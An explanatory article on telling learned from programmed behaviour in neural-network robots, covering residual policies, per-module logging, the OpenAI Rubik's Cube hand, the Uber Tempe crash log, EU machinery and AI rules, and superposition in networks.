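# The black box problem in neural-network robots, and how to tell learned from programmed behaviour

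## What "learned", "programmed" and "black box" mean in a robot

For most of the history of robotics, programmers wrote code that specified how a robot should move in response to what it sensed. Many recent robots use a neural network, a mathematical function that engineers train on data, for part or all of that step. If a robot arm slows as a person approaches, a programmer may have written a rule for slowing, or the network may have learned the response from examples, and the two look the same to an observer. Engineers can read a rule in the code, but when they open the network they find millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers call the difficulty of explaining a robot's behaviour from these numbers the black box problem.

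### The basic vocabulary

A *policy* is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) writes it as π(u | x), the action u given the state x. A policy may be a lookup table, a formula with adjustable parameters or a procedure that searches through possible moves, so the term doesn't specify whether a person wrote it or training produced it. A *controller*, in the narrow sense, is the fast, low-level part that turns an intended motion into motor commands and corrects errors as they arise. In the textbook's example of a quadrotor drone, a planner produces a new path about 10 times a second and a flight controller tracks that path at about 200 times a second. Many papers use "controller" for the whole policy.

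A *neural network* processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce an error score. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the robot works.

In *imitation learning*, the network trains on examples from an expert, called demonstrations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, adjusts the weights until the network's actions match the recorded ones. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that the designer does not have to specify every movement. Demonstrations often come from teleoperation, which *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, describes as a human making the decisions and the robot carrying them out mechanically. *Reinforcement learning* works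 by trial and error. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) defines it by feedback in the form of rewards or penalties, which the policy uses to adjust. Someone has to supply the reward, but not the correct action.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained network further for a particular task. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes two ways to do this, with expert demonstrations and through online interaction with the environment. With demonstrations, training reduces the average difference between the chunk of upcoming actions that the network predicts and the chunk that the expert performed.

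A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) require that the model generate the control commands itself, which excludes systems in which a network only selects from a list of ready-made skills. In such systems, the choice of skill and the movement itself can have quite different origins. Some VLAs produce their movements in a separate part of the network, called the *action expert*.

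A *rollout* is one complete run of a policy on a task, in simulation or on a real robot.

### Two senses of "black box"

The older sense of "black box" comes from electrical engineering. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes an engineer with a sealed box that has input and output terminals. The engineer may apply any voltage or shock to the input, watch the output, and deduce what he can about the contents. Engineers sometimes faced this problem in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

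In Ashby's set-up, the experimenter has only a long record of the box's input and output states, and everything he can know about the box is a rearrangement of that record. Ashby gives the example of a circuit that should conduct only when two relays are both energised. Two contacts in series will do this, but indefinitely many other circuits will too. He concluded that "the behaviour does not specify the connexions uniquely". Similarly, if a written rule and a trained network would give a robot the same output for every input, an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which one it uses.

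The limit holds for a given choice of inputs and outputs, though, and Ashby also noted that an experimenter can enlarge the choice by taking more variables into account. This is easy with a neural network, because anyone with the file can print every weight and log every *activation*, meaning every number the network computes internally on the way from image to movement. But these numbers don't come with an explanation of what they mean, and "black box" now refers to this problem. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty to the fact that nobody explicitly programmed the model for the task and to the model's often very large size. Superposition, in which a network can pack several unrelated meanings into the same neurons, is also part of the difficulty.

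*Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid-robot company Figure AI, reports that a network with 10 million parameters, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and in simulation, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ for whole-body motion. These are the company's own figures, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that the announcement gave no error rates or number of attempts. The difference between learned and programmed control does not depend on how well the robot performs. An engineer can search even 109,504 lines of code for the word "balance", find the relevant function and follow it step by step, but cannot search 10 million weights that way.

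Opacity is also different from randomness, although people in the industry often mention them together. In The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, an AFP report from a 2026 trade fair, John Black of the robot maker Brain Corp makes both complaints about VLAs: "they're non-deterministic, they're a black box". A ten-line program that rolls a die is unpredictable but easy to read. If a network has fixed weights and no random sampling, it gives the same output for the same input every time, but that doesn't make it any easier to understand.

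### Where a behaviour came from, and whether it adapts

People who ask whether a robot's behaviour is "hard-coded" are usually asking two questions at once. One is about *origin*, whether a person wrote the behaviour or it came from training. The other is about *flexibility*, whether the behaviour changes when the situation changes. Many programmed behaviours are flexible, and many learned ones are rigid.

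Suppose the drone's planner consists entirely of hand-written search code. If a branch falls across the route, the map updates and the planner finds a path around it within a fraction of a second, even though no programmer foresaw that branch. Even factory robots are less rigid than their reputation suggests. Gammelli and colleagues point out that engineers may not prescribe a welding robot's exact motor commands, since precise work often needs feedback. The designers do fix in advance the range of variation that the robot will meet.

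A trained network can still behave inflexibly. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested VLAs on a modified version of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, in which the instruction was changed to name a different object in the same scene. In nearly all rollouts, the model carried out the original task anyway. In one case, the instruction named the tomato sauce, but the arm performed the movement for the butter. The model had learned that movement in training, without a programmer writing a rule for it.

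Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, found a subtler rigidity, also in simulation. He made familiar objects heavier and signalled the change either in words or by showing the contents. A milk carton, for instance, went from 31.7 to 308.9 grams, and the instruction now called it "the full carton of milk". Xu then took the ten commands that followed each grasp and calculated a ratio, R, by dividing the average difference between the commands for the heavy and the original object by the average difference between repeated runs with the same object. An R of about 1 means the extra weight changed the commands no more than running the task again would.

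In the worded version, five of the six VLAs scored between 0.99 and 1.05 on the vertical part of the lift. The sixth, SmolVLA, scored 1.38 and lifted more slowly, as people do with heavy things, but it did the same when the instruction called the object empty. When the contents were visible, two other models raised the heavier object *faster*.

Xu's result shows only that the models are rigid with respect to mass. A policy that ignores weight may still adjust very well to where the carton stands. The models also had little reason to learn about weight, because LIBERO gives every object the same density, so an object's mass followed its size in training. We can only say whether a policy adapts once we specify the change it has to adapt to.

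### A test for "learned"

We can define learned and programmed behaviour by whether it depends on the training data, regardless of how it looks. Training combines this data with everything that people wrote, including the control code, the layout of the network and the training procedure, to produce a policy. Suppose we keep everything that people wrote the same, retrain the robot on different data, and put it in the same situation. The behaviour was *learned* if it changes, and *programmed* if it stays the same whatever the data.

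The test's usefulness depends mostly on the choice of D′. An untrained network produces more or less arbitrary output, so nearly everything a trained network does depends on its data in a trivial sense. To be useful, the test needs a specific change to the data, for example "the same demonstrations, minus those in which the operator slowed down near people". Two training runs on identical data can also produce different networks if they start from different random weights, so a fair comparison needs several runs on each side. For a large VLA this is mostly a thought experiment, since few people can afford to retrain one repeatedly to settle a question about one movement. It still defines what the cheaper methods are meant to estimate.

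The definition classifies some behaviour in ways that may seem odd at first. If a hand-written script steers a robot through a thousand demonstrations and a network learns to copy them, the network's behaviour is learned, even though it reproduces a rule that somebody typed, because other demonstrations would have produced different behaviour. Conversely, a rule that nobody wrote directly can count as programmed. Gammelli and colleagues work through a small stock-keeping problem in which an algorithm uses costs and demand probabilities to compute the best ordering policy, which is to order one unit when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise. This policy counts as programmed because people wrote the costs, the probabilities and the algorithm, and there was no training data. If the probabilities had come from past sales records, the same rule would have depended on data, and the classification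 would be less clear.

The distinction between learned and programmed behaviour blurs further because people also shape the learned part. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* lists the quality and coverage of the demonstrations, the form of the robot's observations, and the design of the network as influences on the result. In reinforcement learning, an engineer may write a penalty for moving fast near people. The robot then learns to slow down through trials, but the engineer intended that behaviour. Some of the rigidity of learned behaviour also comes from what people programmed. Several VLAs output a chunk of upcoming movements at a time (50 steps in three of the models that Xu tested), and the robot carries out the chunk before the network generates another. An engineer chose how long the robot commits to each chunk of learned movements.

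So "learned" in this sense does not mean that no human is behind the behaviour. It means that the explanation runs through the data.

### One behaviour, four sources

An imaginary robot arm on a workbench picks up a cup, carries it to a tray and puts it down. It slows when a person comes near. The arm uses ordinary parts: a camera, a VLA fine-tuned on demonstrations, control code and a network connection. If a visitor sees it slow down once, at least four things could have caused it.

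| Source | Why the arm slowed | What would remove the slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A programmer capped the speed whenever a sensor detects a person within one metre | Editing the rule |
| Learned response | Operators slowed near people in many demonstrations, and the network now responds to a person in the image | Retraining on demonstrations in which operators kept their speed |
| Memorised demonstration | In one demonstration the operator slowed halfway to the tray, and the network replays that run, with or without a person there | Retraining without that demonstration, or with more varied ones |
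| Remote human | Somebody watching the camera feed eased off the controls | A different operator |

A memorised demonstration comes from learning, since the robot would not have it if trained on different data, but it is as rigid as people expect programmed behaviour to be. This makes it the easiest of the four to misclassify. The visitor happened to walk up when the replayed run would have slowed anyway.

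A remote person may be controlling a robot even when it is a real product. At the trade fair that AFP covered, Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense said that most humanoids on show were either teleoperated or followed very specific paths and chores. The Straits Times reports that 1X launched its home robot Neo as ready for consumers while a person off to the side was steering it.

The sources can also combine. If the control code uses the lower of the network's output speed and the written limit, the robot's speed may come from the network at one moment and from the limit at the next, within a single trip to the tray.

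### Why the answer matters

The most practical reason to find out what produces a behaviour is that the repair depends on it. Suppose the arm slows too late. If a written rule makes it slow at one metre, an engineer can change the distance to two and test the change. If the response is learned, there is no such number to edit, so the team has to collect new demonstrations, retrain, and check that the arm still picks up cups. If the slowdown is memorised, the team needs more varied data, and more copies of the same demonstration could make the problem worse. If a remote operator is controlling the arm, the operator may only need a better camera angle.

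Safety approval depends on the same distinction. An assessor can read a written speed limit, check the sensor it relies on and test around the one-metre mark. For a learned response, the assessor must rely mainly on the situations that somebody has tried. Camera feedback helps the robot recover from deviations, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* cautions that it does not ensure that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation. Black told AFP that end-to-end VLAs are "nowhere close to reaching the safety levels required". He offered no measurements, and he has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells robots that keep to narrow tasks. Engineers can constrain a network with written limits on grip force or distance from people, which an assessor can examine without understanding the network. This helps only if the person's protection comes from the limit rather than from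 the network's learned tendency to slow the robot.

Who is responsible for a robot's action also depends on whether it was programmed, learned or remotely controlled. Responsibility for a written rule lies with whoever wrote and approved it. Responsibility for a learned response is spread more widely, among the people who chose the data, performed the demonstrations and decided that the result was good enough to deploy. When a human controls the robot remotely, responsibility lies with that operator and whoever set up the work. If the arm hits somebody and investigators blame the network for an operator's slip, the company will retrain a model that had no part in the accident and leave the operator with the same poor view of the bench.

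## Robots with separate programmed and learned parts: recording which part acted

The possible causes of the arm's slowing are easiest to tell apart when the robot's code and network are in separate modules. Each module then produces its own output. If the robot records these outputs before anything else changes them, an engineer can later check which module output the lower speed, without having to understand how the network computed it.

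### The layers and the log

Most such robots have about four layers. A task planner chooses each step in turn, for example picking up a cup and then carrying it to a tray. A policy, the learned layer in many recent robots, chooses the movements for that step, and a low-level controller carries them out. Safety limits reduce any command that exceeds a fixed speed or force.

Any layer can be code or a network, so separating the layers doesn't always separate programmed from learned behaviour. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation*, a page from a student project, describes a robot that combines a VLA, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, with a whole-body controller meant to cope with the weight of the boxes the robot carries. The controller was also trained, using reinforcement learning, so a log of which layer acted would only distinguish one learned part from another.

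To attribute an action afterwards, an engineer needs the following for every control step:

- the sensor readings and images that each part received, and when they arrived
- the planner's current goal, and the versions of the code and the network's weights
- what each part asked for, before anything combined or limited the requests
- the way the requests were combined, and any limit that changed the result
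- the final command, and the movement that the robot's sensors then measured
- any commands from a person at the controls

The separate requests are the easiest to lose because the motors need only the final command. The arrival times matter for networks that output a chunk of movements at once. If the arm slows on the fortieth step of a 50-step chunk, the network chose that speed from an image taken before the chunk began, so it can't have been reacting to a person who walked up after that.

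Suppose hand-written code commands the cup-carrying arm to move at 0.30 metres per second, and a network adds a correction to that speed. A hand-written safety limit caps the total at 0.10 whenever a sensor detects a person within one metre. When a person steps up to the bench, the code still commands 0.30, the network adds −0.12, and the limit cuts the sum from 0.18 to 0.10. From the logs of these values, we can calculate what the arm would have done at that instant with some of the parts switched off.

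| Parts switched on | Sum before the limit (m/s) | Speed commanded (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, network and limit | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rule and limit | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rule and network | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rule only | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Switching off the network doesn't change the arm's speed while the limit is on, so the limit set the speed. Without the limit, the network would still have slowed the arm to 0.18. An engineer who saw only the final command couldn't tell that the network had contributed anything, and one who saw only the network's output might credit it with the whole slowdown.

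If the correction had been −0.25, the sum would have been 0.05 and the limit would not have changed it. The *maximum* speed near a person is programmed, because retraining cannot raise it above 0.10 as long as the sensor works, but any lower speed may be learned.

The table is valid for only one instant. Without the limit, the arm would be further along a moment later, so the camera would show a different scene and the network might add a different correction. Finding out how the whole trip would have gone requires running it again with the part switched off.

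Other robots switch between controllers instead of adding their outputs. This makes attribution simpler because only one controller acts at a time. The log should record the name of the active controller and the condition that triggered the switch.

### Residual policies

Researchers call a policy that adds a learned correction to an existing controller a residual policy. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, write it as

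π_θ(s) = π(s) + f_θ(s)

where s is the state, π is the existing controller, f_θ is the network's correction (the residual) and θ stands for the network's weights. Training changes only θ. Because π(s) does not contain θ, it drops out of the gradient, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights. Engineers can therefore add a residual to almost any existing code that outputs continuous movements, even if they cannot differentiate that code.

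Silver and colleagues initially set the network's last layer to zero, so the robot began by doing exactly what the controller commanded. They then trained the residual by reinforcement learning in six simulated tasks. For five of these, they started from hand-designed controllers, each with a different weakness. The approximate success rates were as follows.

| Task | Weakness of the controller | Controller alone | Controller plus residual | Network trained without the controller |
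|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Plans with coarse approximations | 50% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Push a slippery block | Expects over five times the friction | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick and place | Overreacts, so the arm oscillates | 50% | 100% | 100%, with about ten times the data |
| Drag a block with a hook, noisy sensors | Expects exact positions | 15% | 80% | no real success |
| Drag varied objects with a hook over bumps | Expects a plain cube on a flat table | 55% | just under 80% | no real success |

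The robot needed both the code and the network for the hook tasks, so it makes little sense to credit just one of them. Silver and colleagues describe a range of cases, from a nearly perfect controller that the residual only corrects slightly to a controller whose output is little more than a hint about where to start exploring. The formula is the same throughout, so engineers can't tell from the design alone how much of the behaviour is programmed.

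A controller can also influence what a network learns without adding to its output afterwards. As a comparison, Silver and colleagues let the controller choose some of the actions during training, then left it out of the finished policy. With the varied objects, this network did slightly better than the controller. A log of the finished robot would record only the network's actions, so it would not show that the controller had helped to train it.

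Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) tried the same design on a real arm in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*. The arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-written controller and the combined policy each succeeded in all 20 trials. When the blocks were tilted at random by up to 20 degrees, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the combined policy in 15 of 20. After about three hours of practice, the network had learned to nudge the blocks into place, which the team considered very difficult to specify by hand. Some of the arm's gentleness was still programmed, because both parts ran on top of a motor controller that the team had designed to tolerate contact.

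The training procedure for these robots already records most of what engineers need to tell which part acted. At each step, the program computes the network's action, adds the controller's, and sends the sum to the arm. It stores the network's action, not the sum, in the memory used for training. To trace actions after deployment, engineers mainly have to keep recording the network's and controller's actions separately.

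They also have to check where each term came from, since the base of a residual policy isn't always code. Johannink and colleagues used a policy trained in simulation as the base in one experiment. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), the base is a network that copies demonstrations. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), it is a person whose commands a network corrects, so the behaviour of a remote-controlled robot may also be partly learned. *Residual MPC* (2025) keeps a more traditional base for walking robots, a model predictive controller, which repeatedly predicts the next few moments and picks the best commands. *REFINEPPO* (2026) uses residuals without any outside controller. A single network corrects its own proposal several times before the robot moves, so a log of the corrections would show only the stages of one learned decision.

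### When the network has adapted to the rule

The two terms of the sum are separate in the log, but they weren't separate in training. Silver and colleagues make this explicit in their mathematics. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a takes the robot from state s to state s′. The network then trains in a modified world with the probabilities

T^(π)(s, a, s′) = T(s, π(s) + a, s′)

in which every action has the controller's output added to it before anything happens. For the purposes of training, the controller is part of the environment. A rule that always pushes too far to the left has much the same effect as a table that slopes to the left, and the network learns to compensate for either.

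Johannink and colleagues tested this by adding a constant error to the arm's commands. In simulation, the hand-written controller did worse as the error grew, while the combined policy's average score hardly changed, because the network could learn to cancel the error. This is an advantage for performance, as they say, but it complicates attribution, because a large correction from the network may reflect a fault in the hand-written controller rather than anything in the scene.

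In the cup-carrying arm, perhaps 0.30 metres per second was always too fast for a full cup, and the network learned to subtract 0.12 because that prevented spills. An engineer reading the log might wrongly conclude that the network had learned to be careful around people. If she then lowers the rule's speed to 0.18, the network may still subtract 0.12, and the arm will move at only 0.06. Some designs feed the base action into the network so that its correction can change with the rule, but the correction cannot be relied on for a base action that never occurred in training.

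A safety limit can hide even more if it was active during training. Near a person, requested speeds of 0.12 and 0.90 are both cut to 0.10. They produce the same movement and normally the same reward, so training doesn't favor the lower request. The network may learn to request 0.90 next to people without anyone noticing until somebody raises the limit or the sensor fails. We can infer this risk from how the reward works, but not how often networks develop such habits. Engineers can check for it by logging requests before the limit applies and measuring how often, and by how much, the limit reduces them.

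There is also some evidence that a residual can still help after its base controller changes. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) describes residuals trained in simulation on top of one controller. The team later changed the controller and moved to the real robot, and was surprised to find that the old residuals still improved performance. How much a residual depends on its base controller therefore varies, and changing the controller and running the trained robot again measures that dependence.

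### The Rubik's Cube hand

The best-known dispute about programmed and learned parts concerns a five-fingered robot hand from the AI company OpenAI. OpenAI opened its announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), by saying it had "trained a pair of neural networks to solve the Rubik's Cube". One network estimated the state of the cube from camera images, and the other moved the fingers. Further down the page, OpenAI mentions that Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional program for solving the cube, chose which faces to turn.

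The accompanying paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), states more clearly that the key problem was sensing and control, not finding the solution. The team chose the two kinds of step that the hand performs, which are turning the top face by 90 degrees and flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. They made this choice because turning the top face had proved far simpler than turning the others, and it is why the hand never deliberately turns a side face. The team also set the maximum force of each motor manually. The finger movements came from reinforcement learning in simulation.

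For the scored trials, Akkaya and colleagues had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled one. They used the same sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips each time, so the success rates measure only how well the hand carried out a fixed sequence of moves. The best policy completed the full sequence in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6 of 10. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the angles also had to come from cameras, the hand completed half the sequence in 2 of 10 trials and never finished it.

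*Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) covers the argument that followed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the work impressive but mischaracterised, and proposed the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning". He also wrote that the success rate was zero for a fully scrambled cube without sensors. Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, replied "Not true Gary." The results in OpenAI's paper are closer to Marcus's claim, although ten failures don't prove the true rate is zero.

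OpenAI did disclose the algorithm, but many readers came away with the wrong idea. Wiltz wrote that the company had taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube", but that part was not trained. MIT Technology Review's headline, *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, gave the same impression. Liang and Kurenkov's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* correctly described the division between programmed and learned parts, and quoted press reports that the robot had learned the task "without needing to be specifically programmed". Marcus's title would have prevented much of this misunderstanding.

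The division also helps to diagnose mistakes. Akkaya and colleagues saw the hand occasionally turn the wrong face, turn it back, and carry on with the original step. The requested step stayed the same throughout, so both the mistake and the recovery must have happened in the learned part. If the requested step had been wrong, engineers would have needed to check the solver or the reading of the cube it had received.

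### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's log recorded how the system classified each object, the path it predicted for the object, and the actions it planned and carried out. The US National Transportation Safety Board used these records to reconstruct the final seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

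| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
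| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, plan to slow down gradually |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its classification of her kept changing. Uber's developers had made this problem worse by designing the software to ignore an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. After each change, the system treated her as if she had just appeared, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

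The braking delay was also a design decision. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. If the car still couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

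We can use the log to work out what changing each rule might have achieved. By the time the delay began, avoiding the woman already required harder braking than the design allowed, so removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash. Harder braking could have reduced the speed of the impact, though. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it might have predicted her path sooner. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid the collision.

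The system also included a human operator, who had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The NTSB's account of the classification process describes the sensors and the possible classifications, but it doesn't identify the classifier as a neural network. The case still shows how investigators can separate the parts of an automated system, however each part is built. Investigators could see from the log when the classification changed from "vehicle" to "unknown", but the entries don't explain why it changed.

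### Event recorders for robots

The NTSB depended on Uber for this data, and could reconstruct the crash because the company had recorded it in such detail. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka have proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", named after an aircraft's flight recorder, which would store sensor data and information about the robot's internal decisions. IEEE 7001, a technical standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators.

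A recorder helps separate learned from programmed behaviour only if it stores each part's request before the robot combines them. These requests take up little space. If a robot has 30 joints and four layers, and each layer outputs one four-byte number per joint a thousand times a second, the requests come to about 1.7 gigabytes an hour. One camera recording uncompressed colour video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second produces about 100 gigabytes an hour. Designers may therefore keep all the requests but only the last few minutes of video, and save the video permanently when something goes wrong. Without the images, however, nobody can rerun the network later to see how it would have responded if a limit or rule had been different.

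### Where EU law draws the line

Whether people wrote a machine's behaviour also has consequences under European law. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the EU's AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of an AI system. Recital 12, in the Act's introductory text, says that the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people to carry out operations automatically. At first sight, this resembles the distinction between programmed and learned behaviour.

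The definition of an AI system depends on whether the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as quoted in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but it doesn't have to, so a network with fixed weights can qualify. Some systems without any training data can qualify too. According to Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the Commission includes systems that reason from predefined rules and facts but excludes basic data processing and systems that merely improve mathematical optimisation.

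A written speed limit that compares a distance with one metre presumably falls outside the definition of an AI system. Kociemba's algorithm is harder to classify because it follows written rules but works out a new solution for each cube. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, complains that the examples lack an obvious logic and that the guidelines magnify the recital's contradictions about human-defined rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission says in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* that it will update them as necessary.

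For most robots in factories and workshops, the more important law will soon be the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The Northern Ireland Assembly notes that it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy, says a correction moved the date from 14 January.

The regulation's list of high-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" (Baker McKenzie, 2025) and machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers can't certify these products themselves and must involve an independent body, according to *EU Machinery Regulation* by Nemko, a certification company.

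"Self-evolving" does not clearly describe a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The word could cover any behaviour that came from training, or only behaviour that keeps changing in use. Another passage of the regulation, quoted by IBF Solutions, requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life. That passage suggests the narrower reading, but the reference to machine learning in the high-risk list is compatible with the broader one.

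On the broader reading, the cup-carrying arm may avoid this high-risk category if the written limit of 0.10 metres per second protects people and the network has no safety function. If the manufacturer instead relies on the network's learned slowing to protect people, the network is performing a safety function, and an independent body has to assess it. Manufacturers would then have a good reason to keep protection in a separate written part.

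The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus moves machinery from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act, which excludes it from the Act's technical obligations in favour of rules for the sector, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The Omnibus also amends the Machinery Regulation to add requirements from the AI Act. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore now matters more for robots.

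### Fewer written parts

Some robot makers are removing the boundaries between programmed and learned parts that make it possible to tell which part acted. Figure's *Helix* describes an earlier system in which a vision-language-action model (VLA) controlled a humanoid's upper body. Its successor, Helix 02, controls the whole body, using a network that Figure says replaced 109,504 lines of C++. Figure doesn't say in its announcement what hand-written code remains, such as code that limits motor force.

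Figure AI contrasts this design with the traditional one, in which a hand-written state machine moves the robot through separate stages: walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp, walk again. The company calls the handoffs between stages slow and brittle, but they make a failure easier to investigate. From a log of the stages, an investigator can tell that a robot fell during "reach", for example, and which controller was active.

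Helix 02 has three layers, all of them neural networks. System 2 interprets the scene and the spoken or written request, System 1 produces target positions for the joints 200 times a second, and System 0 turns these into motor commands 1,000 times a second. Engineers can still read the joint targets. If System 1 sets a target knee angle of 40 degrees and the knee reaches only 25, an engineer can start by checking System 0 or the motor.

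System 2 sends System 1 what Figure calls latents, lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, rather than a readable command. An engineer can record every list and still not know whether a particular one stands for carrying the bowls to the counter or going back for the cups.

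## Why a neural network's decisions are hard to read

A single trained network that turns camera images into movements has no separate modules whose outputs an engineer could log and compare. Even a response simple enough to write in one line of code is hard to find in the network.

### The same response in code and in weights

When a programmer writes "if distance is below 0.5 m, stop", an engineer can tell from that line what the robot measures, when it reacts and what it does.

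A network can learn the same response from demonstrations without storing the number 0.5 anywhere. For example, 200 of its neurons, the small units that make up each layer, might respond more strongly the closer a person is, each slowing the arm slightly. With a person half a metre away, each neuron would reduce the arm's speed by 0.0015 metres per second, and together they would cancel a speed of 0.30 metres per second. The threshold is the distance at which these reductions add up to 0.30.

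If the engineer switches off one of these neurons, the arm creeps forward at 0.0015 metres per second instead of stopping, so she may conclude that the neuron hardly matters. She would get the same result by switching off any one of the 200, although together they are the only reason the arm stops. She can't easily move the threshold either, because the same neurons probably contribute to other behaviour, and stronger weights might also change how the arm grips a cup.

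When a network represents one thing through the joint activity of many neurons, researchers call this a *distributed representation*. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi compares it to a phone number in someone's memory. The first digit is probably in "a bunch of synapses", and no particular spot in the brain holds it.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that traditional robots are built with motion and control models that engineers can inspect, but that they have no comparably principled way to find out why a vision-language-action model (VLA) failed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) also judge that methods for interpreting VLAs fall far short of what classical robotics offers.

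### Three features in two neurons

A network can also represent more *features*, or properties such as "person nearby", than it has neurons. Researchers call this *superposition*. Each feature corresponds to a particular combination of activations, called a direction, and several features share the same neurons.

Suppose a tiny network has to represent three features, a person, a cup and a tray, with only two neurons. It can place them 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

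- person = (1, 0)
- cup = (−0.5, 0.87)
- tray = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is the activation of neuron 1 and the second is that of neuron 2. To measure how much two directions overlap, we multiply their matching numbers and add the results. For the person and the cup, this gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. The other two pairs have the same overlap. Directions at right angles have zero overlap, but two dimensions have room for only two such directions.

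Later layers can detect a feature by calculating the overlap between its direction and the current activations. If only a person is present, the result is 1 for the person and −0.5 each for the cup and the tray. Many networks replace negative results with zero, which correctly leaves only the person. This works less well when several features are present at once, because their activations add up.

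| In the scene | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Read as person | Read as cup | Read as tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tray | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person and cup | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cup and tray | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all three features are present, their activations cancel completely, so the network can't distinguish a full scene from an empty one. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

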